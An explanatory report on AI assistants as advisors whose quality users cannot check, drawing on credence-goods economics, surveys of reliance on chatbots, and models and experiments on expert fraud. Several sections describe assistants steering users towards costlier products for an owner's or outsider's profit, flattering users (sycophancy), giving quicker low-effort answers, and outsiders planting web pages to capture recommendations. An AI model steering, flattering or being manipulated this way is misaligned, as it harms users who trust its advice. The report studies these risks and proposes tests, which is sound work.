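# Trusted AI advisors, the incentive to capture them, and remedies from markets for expert advice

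## What a captured advisor is and why its advice is hard to check

Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini which treatment to seek, where to put their savings and what to buy. Economists have studied this sort of advice since the 1970s in markets where it comes from people, such as doctors, car mechanics and financial advisers. These sellers know better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and often the buyer does not find out even after the purchase. Economists call what they sell a credence good, because the buyer has to take its quality on trust. That leaves room for capture, in which an interest other than the user's has a lasting influence over an advisor's recommendations.

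Suppose a woman of 35 wants to save 2,400 dollars a year for retirement and asks an assistant which of two index funds to choose. Both funds follow the same stock market index, so they earn the same before fees, but one charges 0.2 percent a year and the other 0.7 percent. The assistant recommends the second, sensibly citing the provider's long record, and she takes the advice. If the index returns 5 percent a year, she has about 141,000 dollars after thirty years. The cheaper fund would have left her with about 154,000. Her statements never show the missing 13,000 dollars, and since her balance rose in most years, as the assistant had told her it would, she has no reason to question the advice.

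She could have compared the two fees herself in a minute, but real products are often harder to compare. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes a choice between two providers whose funds follow the same index. Each provider charges a commission β on every purchase and a management fee α, which it takes from the final sum. A saver who pays in an amount x each period ends up with (x − β)(1 − α) multiplied by the growth of the index. That growth is the same for both funds, so which provider is better depends on the fees and on x, but not on the market. If the first provider charges 1 dollar per purchase and 4 percent at the end, and the second charges 4 dollars and 2 percent, the first is better for someone who pays in 100 dollars a month (99 × 0.96 = 95.04, against 96 × 0.98 = 94.08). The second is better for someone who pays in 500. For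 each of these savers one choice is wrong, although to most savers it looks like a trade-off on which reasonable people could differ.

A medical test can be even harder to judge. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to pay for a full-body scan, has the scan and gets a clean result. They can't tell from the result whether a cheap blood test, or no test at all, would have served them as well, even though the scan feels like good value.

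### Search, experience and credence goods

The usual classification sorts goods by when the buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge a search good before paying, as with the colour of a coat or the price of a flight, but they learn about an experience good by using it, as with a restaurant meal or a mattress. Phillip Nelson drew up this classification in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973, with repair services as their typical example, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). If a car needs only an engine adjustment but gets a new engine, it runs just as well. The owner can see that it runs, but not whether the cheaper adjustment would have been enough.

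A service is a credence good because the seller knows more about it than the customer does, so the same service can be one for some customers and not for others. A patient with medical training can often judge whether a proposed operation is necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer repeat a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. We would expect this difference if surgeons exploited lay patients, but it does not prove that they do, because doctors' families may be healthier or warier of surgery.

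### Three kinds of fraud

A seller can exploit a customer who cannot check in three ways. Overtreatment is providing or recommending more than the customer needs, like the new engine. Undertreatment is providing or recommending too little to solve the problem. Overcharging is billing for more than the seller provided, as when the mechanic adjusts the engine and charges for a new one.

An assistant seldom repairs anything or sends a bill, so the three frauds take different forms. Overtreatment becomes recommending an unneeded product, such as life insurance for someone with no dependants. Undertreatment becomes leaving out a warning, as when the assistant puts a user's chest pain down to a strained muscle without mentioning a doctor, or recommends a loan without mentioning the penalty for early repayment. The nearest thing to overcharging is recommending a more expensive option of equal quality,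 like the fund at 0.7 percent. The match is not exact, since the saver does get the fund she pays for, but the money moves in the same way. Dulleck and Kerschbamer treat overcharging as a pure transfer from customer to seller, whereas the other two frauds also waste something, either a treatment nobody needed or a benefit the customer goes without. Overcharging still does damage in the long run, because people who have paid too much put off the next repair or check-up.

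An advisor can commit any of these frauds by steering, which means recommending an option because it pays the advisor or its sponsor, not because it suits the user best.

Customers are most likely to notice undertreatment, because their car still won't start after the repair. Even this check is weaker for advice, because a user who has never heard of a tax relief won't notice that it is missing.

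Customers who cannot judge an expert's work have relied on other protections. Liability makes the expert answer for a problem left unsolved or a harm caused, as a warranty does. Verifiability means the customer can see which treatment the expert provided, though not whether it was needed. A car owner gets some verifiability by asking for the replaced part. Certification is a third party's published judgement that an advisor or product meets a standard. Reputation is what customers expect of an expert from past conduct, and the business that expectation brings. The economists' formal model of these markets depends mainly on liability and verifiability.

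### Which AI advice is a credence good

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) applies this framework to large language models, the technology inside AI assistants. People already use these models for medical, legal and financial advice, and consumers who treat a model as a primary source of such knowledge cannot adequately evaluate its expertise. In all three fields, results come late and depend partly on luck. A retirement fund's performance depends mostly on the market. Some patients get better on the wrong drug or worse on the right one, and a contract clause that an assistant drafted badly may go unread for ten years.

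Advice on choosing a supplier is also hard to check. A small firm that asks an assistant which payroll software to buy will find out whether the software works, but probably not whether a competitor's would have done the same job for half the price, because firms don't normally run two payroll systems to compare them.

Users can, however, check much of an assistant's advice themselves. They can judge a restaurant tip by eating there, a recipe by cooking it, and a museum's opening hours by going there. The diner doesn't learn whether the place next door was better, but can try it another time. Purchases vary. The buyer of headphones can hear them, but the buyer of a vitamin supplement, a child's car seat or an extended warranty mostly has to trust somebody. Arguments about credence goods apply to an assistant only to the extent that its users ask questions whose answers they can't check. The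 same person may ask both kinds of question within an hour, and this may matter if people who have found an assistant right about recipes go on to believe it about pensions.

### Capture, honest error and flattery

Three parties have a stake in what an advisor recommends. The user asks for the advice and bears the consequences. The owner is the company that runs the advisor and can change what it recommends, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. An outsider is a seller, a campaign or a state that tries to influence the advisor without running it.

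A captured advisor may serve its owner's interests or an outsider's. An owner that sells advertising in its assistant, or takes a share of the purchases it prompts, has an obvious reason to steer its advice. An outsider has to influence what the assistant reads or pay someone who can steer it. The influence has to last, so a hotel that fools an assistant once with a false web page has not captured it. Capture would be a hotel chain learning what the assistant picks up and so coming first in its answers month after month. Capture can also be limited to one subject, and an assistant biased towards one brand of insurance may give excellent advice on everything else, which makes the bias harder to suspect.

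Plenty of bad advice has nothing to do with capture. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority on assistants that act for their users, lists the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" separately from the risk of errors. An unfaithful agent might steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less, while even faithful agents are prone to errors such as inventing facts.

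A user who follows one bad recommendation loses the same amount whether the advisor was captured or made an honest mistake. Over many answers, however, a captured advisor's mistakes favour a particular party, while honest mistakes should not. This test is useful but not conclusive, because a model that has read a great deal about famous brands may recommend them too often without anyone having arranged it. Human advisors can also be biased without being captured. Greubel and colleagues cite 2021 research in which financial advisors put their own money into the costly products they recommended to clients, apparently because they believed their own advice.

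Assistants also tend to flatter users by agreeing with whatever they already seem to think, which researchers call sycophancy. A user who is keen on a risky share, for example, is told that it is a bold and interesting choice. Because this advice favours the user's own opinion rather than a seller's profit, Greubel and colleagues classify it separately, as a nonstrategic form of influence. Flattery that is only a by-product of training is not capture under the definition above, however much harm it does. It would become capture if an owner noticed that flattered users come back more often and left the flattery in for that reason, because the owner's interest would then sustain it.

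### How many people use assistants for advice, and how many rely on them

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in a February survey of 5,119 people that about half of US adults use AI chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. Forty-four percent use ChatGPT, up from 34 percent a year earlier. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so some people get AI advice without opening a chatbot.

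Usage figures are a poor measure of exposure to capture, though, because someone who asks an assistant and then asks a doctor is much harder to mislead than someone who stops at the first answer. Figures on what people do after they get an answer matter more.

The best figures are on health. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a US health research organisation, 32 percent of adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those who asked about physical health, 42 percent did not follow up with a doctor or other professional, and of those who asked about mental health, 58 percent did not. Some of them presumably had a trivial question or decided to do nothing, so these are upper limits on how many let the chatbot's answer settle the matter. About one in five users gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major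 reason for asking a chatbot, and they may have been unable to get a second opinion. Regular use is growing quickly. KFF (2026) put the share who use AI for health information at least monthly at 29 percent in May, up from 17 percent two years before. In the same poll, 44 percent of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. Narrower wording gives lower numbers, and in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, only 20 percent said they use chatbots for "medical advice".

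Estimates of how many people use AI for financial guidance vary so widely that much of the difference must come from the questions asked and the people sampled. EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026), a consultancy's survey of 18,000 people in 23 countries, is at the high end, with 49 percent having used AI to support savings or investment decisions within six months. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup study at the low end, in which 18 percent of the Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year got some from AI. Since three quarters of adults had sought guidance, that is about 14 percent of all adults.

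*Americans Are Using Chatbots for Financial Advice*, by El Issa and Renter, comes closest to measuring reliance. Their survey for NerdWallet, a financial comparison site, found that 26 percent of US adults had asked a chatbot about personal finance and that 27 percent of those, or about 7 percent of all adults, had acted on its advice. A fifth of those who acted did so immediately, without asking anyone any further questions. Of those who acted, 39 percent said the advice had improved their finances and 29 percent said it had hurt them. These answers deserve little weight, because the saver with the more expensive index fund would have said the advice helped.

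People seem warier of AI advice when shopping. McKinsey's *Shopping gets an AI assist* reports that 19 percent of US AI users had used AI to find or decide on products, brands or services in the past three months. EMARKETER's *Shoppers ask AI for help but don't trust its advice* describes a survey of 1,000 US shoppers in which AI assistants ranked last among trusted sources of recommendations, named by 23 percent. Shoppers also reject about six in ten of the products that AI assistants suggest, according to research cited in Broderick (2026), *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*. Sataua (2026), *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*, reports a Bank of America survey in which 72 percent of Americans did not plan to use AI for their 2026 holiday shopping, up from 49 percent the year before. The survey asked only about intentions, and many respondents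 objected that AI makes gifts less personal, which would not matter for a purchase such as a boiler. Adobe expects visits from AI tools to US retail sites to rise by 130 percent over the same season. Some shoppers also skip the usual check on AI advice. EMARKETER's *Consumers turn to AI for purchase recommendations without using traditional search* reports that 18 percent of consumers had bought something on an AI recommendation without first looking the product up through search.

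Some groups can trust AI a great deal even when average trust is low. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who own investments or are considering them. According to its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, four in five of the less experienced respondents had used AI for help with investing. Of all respondents, 56 percent trusted AI tools, and 38 percent thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone. Forty-four percent thought that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and about a third expected compensation from a public scheme if the advice went wrong, but general-purpose chatbots in Britain come with neither protection.

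## Why trust raises the return to manipulation, and when it deters it

Outsiders generally have more incentive to manipulate an advisor the more people trust it, because capturing an advisor that people ignore gains them nothing. An owner also has future business to lose. Whether trust makes the owner more or less likely to steer the advice depends mainly on whether trusting users still notice when it is bad.

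### A simple illustration

The figures in this illustration are invented. N users ask an assistant which savings account to open, and a share f of them follow its advice. Each user diverted to a worse account is worth m to whoever benefits. An outsider, say a bank, can win the recommendation at a fixed cost k, perhaps by publishing hundreds of web pages for the assistant to read. Its profit is

N·f·m − k

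Suppose there are a million users, m is 10 dollars and k is 3 million dollars. If a fifth of users follow the advice (f = 0.2), the bank would spend 3 million dollars to earn 2 million, so it doesn't manipulate the assistant. If three fifths follow it (f = 0.6), the bank earns 6 million, for a profit of 3 million. It breaks even at f = 0.3. Costs differ across banks, so more of them find manipulation worthwhile as f rises. These values of f are plausible, since the corresponding share in the NerdWallet survey was just under 0.3.

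The owner can earn m as well, for example by taking a commission from the bank. But users who find out may leave, and each takes away future business worth v. If d is the probability of detection, the owner's expected gain is

N·f·(m − d·v)

Steering pays only if m is greater than d·v. The share f does not affect this condition because greater trust raises the owner's potential gain and loss from steering in the same proportion. If m is $10 and v is $40, steering pays when d is below 0.25, however many users follow the advice. When d is above 0.25, steering loses money, and more trust increases the loss.

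Trust may also lower d, the probability of detection, since people who trust an advisor have less reason to check what it tells them. Suppose d = 0.5(1 − f). As f rises from 0.2 to 0.6, d falls from 0.40 to 0.20, and the owner's better option changes from honesty to steering only because users check less.

More trust can also deter manipulation. Suppose each user who follows the advice has a one-in-a-million chance of discovering the steering and publicising it, and that everyone then finds out. The chance of exposure, d, then rises with the number of followers. With 200,000 followers, d is about 0.18 and steering is more profitable than honesty, but with 600,000 it is about 0.45 and honesty is more profitable.

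| How detection depends on trust | Owner's gain from steering at f = 0.2 | Owner's gain from steering at f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 0.40 | −$1.2 million | −$3.6 million |
| It falls as users check less | −$1.2 million | +$1.2 million |
| It rises because any follower can expose the owner | +$0.5 million | −$4.8 million |

The claim that trust tempts owners to manipulate an advisor's advice is plausible if each user has to detect the manipulation alone, but much less so if one journalist or researcher can expose it to everyone.

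### What a trusting audience is worth

The illustration assumes that every diverted user brings in the same amount. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies an advisor with a different aim. In one example, an analyst knows what a stock is worth and wants the market to value it at b above that. A fraction q of investors take the forecast literally. The rest know how biased the analyst is and subtract the exaggeration. The analyst cares only about the average valuation, and forecasts have no upper limit.

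Under these assumptions, the analyst exaggerates by b/q. Suppose the share is worth 50 dollars and the analyst wants the market to value it at 56. If a fifth of investors are credulous, the analyst forecasts 80. The credulous investors believe the forecast, the others correctly work out that the share is worth 50, and the average valuation is 56. If three fifths are credulous, a forecast of 60 produces the same average.

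The analyst therefore tells a smaller lie when more people are credulous, and does equally well in both cases. This fits poorly with the idea that trust raises the return to manipulation. But the analyst has a target and stops on reaching it, whereas a bank that earns 10 dollars per account always wants another customer.

Trust does raise the analyst's payoff when there is only one client, who may be credulous. No forecast then suits both possibilities, because a credulous client overshoots the analyst's target and a sophisticated one falls short. Kartik and colleagues measure the analyst's loss as the square of the client's distance from the target. The expected payoff is then −b²(1/q − 1), where q is now the probability that the client is credulous. With b at 6, the payoff rises from −144 at q = 0.2 to −24 at q = 0.6. An assistant that answers users one at a time is closer to this version.

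In the older theory, every listener correctly discounts biased advice, so nobody is misled on average and the advisor gains nothing from its bias. This changes if a few listeners are credulous, or even if the advisor only believes, perhaps wrongly, that its listener might be. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) presents a companion model that also produces exaggerated language and biased decisions. But the advice in that model is more precise than it would be if every listener were sophisticated, so an audience can be misled and still learn something.

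Trust can also allow an advisor to charge more. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Money Doctors*, wanted to explain why people pay fund managers who, on average, do worse than the market after fees. In their model, two managers offer the same risky investment to people who are too anxious to buy it alone. Trust in a manager makes the risk feel smaller. Each investor trusts one manager at least as much as the other, and because this trust comes from things like familiarity and advertising, poor returns do not reduce it. Competition between the managers leads both to charge

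fee = θ/(1 + θ) × R/2

R is the return investors expect above that of a safe asset, and θ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how unequally they trust the two managers. If R is 6 percent a year, the fee is zero when investors trust both managers equally (θ = 0), 1 percent at θ = 0.5, and 1.5 percent at θ = 1.

The general level of trust does not appear in the formula. If investors felt half as anxious with both managers, the fee would stay the same but they would invest twice as much, so the managers' income would double. General trust therefore acts like f in the illustration, changing the total at stake but not the margin on each user. The margin rises when people trust one advisor and would not trust its rival in the same way. Someone who has confided in one assistant for years may be in this position.

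Investors in this model, however, are better off with a manager even at high fees, because they would otherwise have left their money in the bank. High fees are therefore not evidence of capture. In *Trust and Delegated Investing*, Weber, Germann and Loos tested the investors' side of the theory in a laboratory. Participants first played a game in which one person sends money to another, who chooses how much to return. The amount returned measured trustworthiness. Acting as investors, participants took substantially more risk with a more trustworthy manager, even one who charged more. The experiment supports the idea that people will pay for trust, though these investors were responding to how managers had actually behaved, not to advertising.

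### Whether users find out

People usually judge an advisor by its record, and a dishonest advisor can plan for this. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a client who deals repeatedly with an advisor and can learn only from its behaviour whether it shares her interests or has opposite ones. An advisor with opposite interests therefore starts by telling the truth, which makes her more willing to rely on it, and exploits her trust later. A good early record is weaker evidence of shared interests than it looks, because an advisor with opposite interests would also have built one.

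Some people find an assistant right about recipes and then ask it about pensions. Suppose the assistant's owner earns nothing by steering a user's choice of recipe but 500 dollars by steering one choice of pension, and the user's future business is worth 40 dollars. Steering the pension choice is profitable even if this user is certain to find out and leave. The owner would hold back only if it risked losing many other users too, or had to pay compensation.

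A client can respond by starting with small questions. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), a later model of repeated advice, finds that the stakes grow over time if the potential conflict of interest is large. Growing stakes give an advisor a reason to stay honest for now, because later questions are worth more than the present one. That reason disappears when the client reaches the biggest question, and for many people choosing a pension is one of the biggest financial questions they face.

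*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisors with imperfect information, such as company insiders and market gurus. Because even an honest advisor is sometimes wrong, a wrong forecast does not prove dishonesty, and an opportunist can mislead the market repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

Suspicion can grow slowly when honest gurus also make mistakes. Suppose you are 80 percent confident that a guru is honest, and that honest gurus' forecasts come true 70 percent of the time and dishonest ones' 50 percent. After one wrong forecast, your confidence should fall only to about 71 percent ((0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.34). If honest gurus were never wrong, it would fall to zero. The guru can also regain confidence by being right next time, even by luck.

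Followers of a guru can compare the forecast with the later price, but the saver with the more expensive index fund has no such comparison to make, and each year of growth should slightly increase her confidence in the assistant. If detection depends on the user's own experience, d is close to zero for this kind of advice. A real chance of detection requires someone to compare the recommended fund with the alternatives.

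### When an owner protects its users' trust

There is a good argument that the more users trust an advisor, the less likely its owner is to steer them, because the owner has more business to lose. An owner whose assistant answers questions on every subject would risk all of that business for a commission on one of them. If a subscriber pays 20 dollars a month, v is 240 dollars for a single year, before costs. An owner that could earn 10 dollars by steering this subscriber should do so only if the chance of losing the subscription is below about 4 percent.

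The argument works if users can detect steering, would otherwise have stayed long enough to be valuable, and have somewhere better to go. Fainmesser and Galeotti (2021), in *The market for online influence*, show how much depends on detection and rivals. They modelled social media influencers who choose what share of their product recommendations to sell to advertisers. Unpaid recommendations are always for good products, while paid ones may be for good or bad products. Followers know what share of each influencer's recommendations is paid, but not which ones. They also get other benefits from following, such as entertaining videos.

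An influencer who sells more recommendations loses followers, and the remaining followers trust each recommendation less, so advertisers pay less for it. This keeps most recommendations honest. In one of the paper's examples, a third of all products are good and followers are fairly quick to find the better influencers. Solving the model's equations for that case shows that about 7 percent of the least entertaining influencer's recommendations are paid, compared with 19 percent of the most entertaining influencer's.

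The restraint disappears if followers and advertisers cannot observe what share of recommendations is paid before they act. Every influencer then sells every recommendation, because selling one more no longer drives anyone away. This is closer to the situation of an assistant's users, who see their own answers but not how often the owner has steered the answers other people get.

Competition limits how many recommendations an influencer sells because disappointed followers can switch to a rival. If followers never moved towards better influencers, each influencer in the same example would sell three quarters of its recommendations. As followers get better at finding the best influencer, that share falls towards zero.

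The most entertaining influencers sell the most because their followers will put up with more. Those followers trust each recommendation less, so the model does not show that trust in advice leads to steering. It suggests a different danger for assistants, that people who depend on one for homework or programming may stay with it even after they start to doubt its advice about insurance.

Labelling paid recommendations does not necessarily reduce their number in this model. Once followers can recognise paid posts, those posts no longer damage trust in the others, so the influencer can sell more of them. *Influencer Dynamics* (Smith, 2024) models the influencer's choices over time, where too many product recommendations may erode the relationship with followers. An influencer who plans to stay in business has more reason to avoid this than one who expects to lose their audience within a year.

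Gennaioli and colleagues found that strong investor loyalty can weaken a manager's concern for reputation in a model where investors hold mistaken beliefs. Suppose two managers compete for investors who overrate a fashionable asset, such as internet shares in the late 1990s. A manager can sell them that asset now and collect higher fees, or buy something they underrate, earn better returns and gain a reputation for skill. If investors trust both managers equally, competition reduces current profits to zero. A manager then gives up nothing by going against the fashion, so the two managers never both pander to their clients.

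The result changes if investors are so attached to their own manager that they would never switch. Both managers then pander if they care little enough about future profits, or if returns depend so much on luck that investors learn little from them about skill. Pandering still reduces future profits, because disappointed clients invest less even though they stay. Gennaioli and colleagues compared only these two extremes because the full model was too complicated to solve in between, so we can't infer from it how much loyalty makes pandering profitable. Still, the same mechanism could lead an owner to tolerate flattery by its assistant if loyal users would blame the market for their losses.

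But competition can also weaken deterrence by reducing v. If rival assistants drive prices down until each user brings in only 15 dollars of future profit, an owner that can earn 10 dollars by steering will do so unless the chance of detection is above two thirds. An owner that is short of cash, or that expects to lose its users to a better model within a year, also has less reason to protect future profit. Owners are most likely to protect trust when they expect to keep their users and earn well from them honestly.

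### Why outsiders have less to lose

An outsider that manipulates an assistant exploits users' trust in someone else's product. If users discover that a bank has manipulated the assistant's answers and leave, the assistant's owner loses their future business. The bank loses the money it spent on the manipulation and the extra customers it gained from it. A well-known bank might also suffer if newspapers named it, but a seller that works through anonymous web pages can try again under another name or move on to another assistant.

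The owner does have a reason to keep outsiders out. If discovering an outsider's manipulation would drive away as many users as discovering the owner's own steering, the manipulation costs the owner N·f·d·v on average. With a million users, and detection falling as trust rises, the owner's expected loss is $3.2 million at f = 0.2 and the outsider's prize is $2 million. At f = 0.6, the loss is $4.8 million and the prize is $6 million. Both have more at stake than before, but the outsider's prize has tripled while the owner's loss has grown by only half. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how much defence it takes to stop it, which may be much less or much more than the attacker spends.

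The owner loses money only from manipulation that users notice. An owner that cares only about profit would therefore fix crude cases, such as a recommendation for a bank that doesn't exist, but spend little on correcting a small, steady bias towards an expensive savings account. An outsider that cannot get past the defences can also offer to pay the owner, who then compares m with d·v, as with any other opportunity to steer.

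### What evidence would settle the question

For outsiders, the useful measure is how much money and effort they put into influencing assistants. More users and more valuable sales should both attract them, so a fair test would compare assistants with similar numbers of people asking about the same product, such as mortgages, where one assistant's users act on its advice more often. If outsiders put no more into influencing that assistant, the claim that trust attracts manipulation is probably wrong. The claim would also fail if trusted assistants were so much harder to influence that the extra money and effort required offset the larger gain.

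For owners, we need to know how the chance of detecting steering varies with users' trust. Researchers could give biased recommendations to people who trust an assistant to different degrees and count how many check the advice and notice the bias. If trusting participants noticed as often as wary ones, trust would not make steering safer for the owner. Researchers would also need to know how often one person's discovery becomes public, because exposure could make a widely trusted assistant the riskiest one to corrupt.

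Evidence on steering itself is harder to interpret. Fainmesser and Galeotti cite a study by Ershov and Mitchell in which more experienced influencers posted a higher share of sponsored content. This fits the idea that influencers build up trust and then profit from it, but experienced influencers also have more followers and more contacts with advertisers. Researchers could test an assistant by asking it the same questions every few months, as people come to rely on it more, and comparing each recommendation with the best product available. If the owner earned money from a growing share of the inferior recommendations, that would support the claim, while a steady or falling share would count against it. Comparing topics would help to rule out honest error. If famous brands are simply overrepresented in a model's training data, it should favour them for restaurants as well as pensions, whereas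 an owner that steers for profit should do so mainly where users can't check.

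## How experts cheat when customers cannot check: the model and its laboratory test

An AI advisor's owner risks losing users' future business if it steers their choices. Dulleck and Kerschbamer modeled experts who face no such risk because each customer comes only once. In their model, experts can still be honest with customers who cannot judge what they need, provided the prices and rules are right. Five years later, they and Matthias Sutter tested the theory in a large experiment and found that one of the two rules it predicted would work made almost no difference.

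### The model step by step

A customer has a problem, such as a car that won't start. The problem is either small or big, and the customer knows only how likely each is. A cheap treatment fixes only a small problem, while an expensive one fixes either kind.

1. Each expert posts a price for the cheap treatment and a price for the expensive one.
2. The customer compares the prices and either picks an expert or stays at home.
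3. The expert examines the car and learns for certain which problem it has.
4. The expert carries out one of the treatments and charges one of the two prices.
5. The customer finds out whether the car starts.

In the last step, the car's owner learns what happened only if the car still won't start, because that means the problem was big and the treatment was the cheap one.

In step 4, liability rules out undertreatment, and verifiability rules out overcharging because experts have to charge for the treatment they carried out. Neither rule forbids overtreatment.

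Dulleck and Kerschbamer also assume that customers are homogeneous, meaning all have the same chance of a big problem and value a repair equally. They assume commitment too, so customers must accept treatment from the expert who diagnosed them. Finally, they assume that experts care only about money, but choose the treatment the customer needs when both treatments are equally profitable. If all these assumptions hold, along with liability or verifiability, every customer gets the right treatment.

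### The standard numbers

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) works out predictions for a market of four experts and four customers, then has AI models play it. A solved problem is worth 10 points to the customer, and an unsolved one is worth nothing. Half of all problems are big. The two treatments cost the expert 2 and 6 points, and prices must be whole numbers. A customer who doesn't visit an expert gets 1.6 points, while an expert without customers gets nothing.

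| Rule | Price charged | Treatment | Average gain per customer | Average gain per expert | Total for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Always the cheap one | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3 (cheap) or 7 (expensive) | The one the customer needs | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | 5 | The one the customer needs | 5 | 1 | 24 |

With no rule, an expert earns most by always carrying out the cheap treatment and charging the high price. Customers expect this, so they value a visit at 5 points, for a one-in-two chance of 10. They could have 1.6 by staying at home, so they will pay at most 3.4. Competition brings the high price down to 3, the lowest whole number that leaves the expert a profit. Nobody is deceived, but half the possible gain is lost, because leaving a big problem unsolved saves the expert 4 points of cost and destroys 10 points of value.

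The market can also disappear. If a solved problem were worth 7 points instead of 10, customers would pay at most 1.9, which is less than the cheap treatment costs, so nobody would trade. Yet proper treatment would produce an average gain of 3 points, almost twice what a customer gets by staying out of the market.

Under liability, customers still can't see which treatment they got, so experts charge everyone the high price. At a price of 5, experts make 3 points on a small problem and lose 1 on a big one. This is overcharging by definition, but customers know in advance that they will in effect pay a flat fee of 5 whatever is wrong.

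### Why equal markups remove the motive to cheat

When customers can verify which treatment they received, an expert's honesty depends on the markup, the difference between a treatment's price and its cost. At prices of 3 and 7, the expert earns 1 point on either treatment and gains nothing by choosing the wrong one.

Suppose an expert raises the high price from 7 to 8. The expensive treatment now earns 2 points and the cheap one still earns 1, so the expert will give everybody the expensive treatment. A customer can expect 10 − 8 = 2 points. If the expert cuts the high price to 6, the expensive treatment earns nothing and everybody gets the cheap one. A customer can then expect 5 − 3 = 2 points. Either one-point change reduces the customer's expected gain from 5 to 2, so a customer has as much reason to worry about a low price for the expensive treatment as about a high one.

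Experts choose equal markups because customers can work out from the posted prices how an expert will behave. This applies even to a monopolist, who in this model charges high prices but still treats customers honestly. A monopolist could charge 6 and 10, treat everyone properly and earn 4 points per customer. Overtreating everyone would earn at most 2 points per customer, because customers who expected it would not pay more than 8. Undertreating everyone would earn at most 1.

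This reasoning requires customers to know what each treatment costs the expert, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede is a very strong assumption. They also doubt that customers would accept equal markups. A garage that makes 300 dollars on a new engine would have to make 300 dollars on a new fuse, and most drivers would tell their friends to avoid it. A fully booked garage can solve this more easily by charging so that every hour of work is equally profitable. An idle garage with the same hourly rate would still prefer the longer job. They therefore advise customers to choose an expert with a long queue.

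An assistant has equal markups if its owner earns the same whatever it recommends. Suppose a user is choosing between laptops at 300 and 900 dollars. A 5 percent commission pays the owner 15 dollars for the first and 45 for the second, which gives the owner a motive to recommend the second. A flat 20 dollars from either seller removes that motive. But the user may do best to keep their old laptop, which earns the owner no commission. The owner therefore still has a motive for overtreatment unless it earns as much when the assistant advises against buying anything. A subscription achieves this if the owner takes no money from sellers.

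A subscription can create the opposite problem when good answers cost more to produce. Comparing forty insurance policies takes more computing than naming a familiar one, but the user pays the same fee for both. If users can't tell the difference, the owner profits from the quicker answer, just as an expert with a single price and no liability profits from the cheap treatment. Equal pay also doesn't remove the incentives of outsiders, who don't appear in the model. The laptop makers still gain from a recommendation and can try to influence it.

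### When customers differ or can walk away

If customers differ and the expert has market power, the expert can again profit from cheating some of them. Suppose a single expert sells verifiable treatments to people with different chances of having a big problem. The expert earns the most by posting two price lists. The first has the same markup on both treatments, and people who probably have a small problem choose it and get a proper diagnosis. On the second, the expensive treatment has a lower price than on the first list but a higher markup than the cheap treatment. People who probably have a big problem choose the second list, and all of them get the expensive treatment, even if they don't need it. If customers differ instead in how much they value a repair, the expert undertreats some of them. Competition between experts removes both the overtreatment and the undertreatment.

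Dulleck and Kerschbamer see a partial resemblance in the computer trade, where warehouses sell a few models at low prices and specialist dealers charge more but give advice. A company would also be selling different qualities of advice to different customers if it offered subscribers a careful assistant and everyone else one that earned commissions.

Dropping commitment causes a problem when liability holds but verifiability does not. Under the flat fee, customers with small problems subsidise those with big ones, so a rival can undercut it. Suppose a diagnosis costs the customer 1 point, prices need not be whole numbers, and experts charge a flat 4, which just covers their average cost. A rival offers small repairs at 2.5 and turns big ones away. Customers do better by trying the rival first, because their expected total cost falls from 5 points to 4.75. The other experts are then left with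 the big problems and have to charge 6. Even after competition has cut the price of a small repair to 2, the average customer's total cost is 5.5, up from the original 5, because half of them now need a second diagnosis.

If price regulation prevents this undercutting, experts may instead overcharge some customers with small problems, while some customers reject an expensive diagnosis and go elsewhere. When treatment is verifiable, neither problem arises, because the price of each treatment can stay close to its cost and customers save nothing by getting a second opinion.

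### The experiment with 936 people

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 students play this market for money. The students played 16 rounds at computers, in groups of four experts and four customers. The values, costs and probabilities were the standard ones, except that an expert who didn't trade also got 1.6 points.

The experimenters switched liability, verifiability, competition and reputation on or off in every combination, which made 16 versions of the market. The software enforced liability and verifiability, so experts could not break either rule. With competition, customers saw the prices of all four experts and chose one. Without it, the computer paired each customer with an expert at random. With reputation, customers could recognise an expert they had met before, but they did not know how that expert had treated other customers.

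Without competition or any rule, the theory predicted no trade, since an expert earns only 1 point at a price of 3 but 1.6 points by staying out. It predicted that with either liability or verifiability added, every customer would trade and get the right treatment.

In the results below, undertreatment is a percentage of treated customers with big problems, and overtreatment is a percentage of treated customers with small ones. Overcharging is the percentage of customers who needed and got the cheap treatment but paid a higher price for the expensive one. The last column shows how much of the possible gain from trade the group achieved. A dash means the rule made that kind of fraud impossible.

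| Rule | Market | Trade | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Over-charging | Average price paid | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neither competition nor reputation | 45% | 53% | 6% | 88% | 7.08 | 18% |
| None | Reputation | 63% | 56% | 6% | 62% | 7.14 | 27% |
| None | Competition | 73% | 73% | 8% | 79% | 5.35 | 13% |
| None | Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 10% | 62% | 5.80 | 14% |
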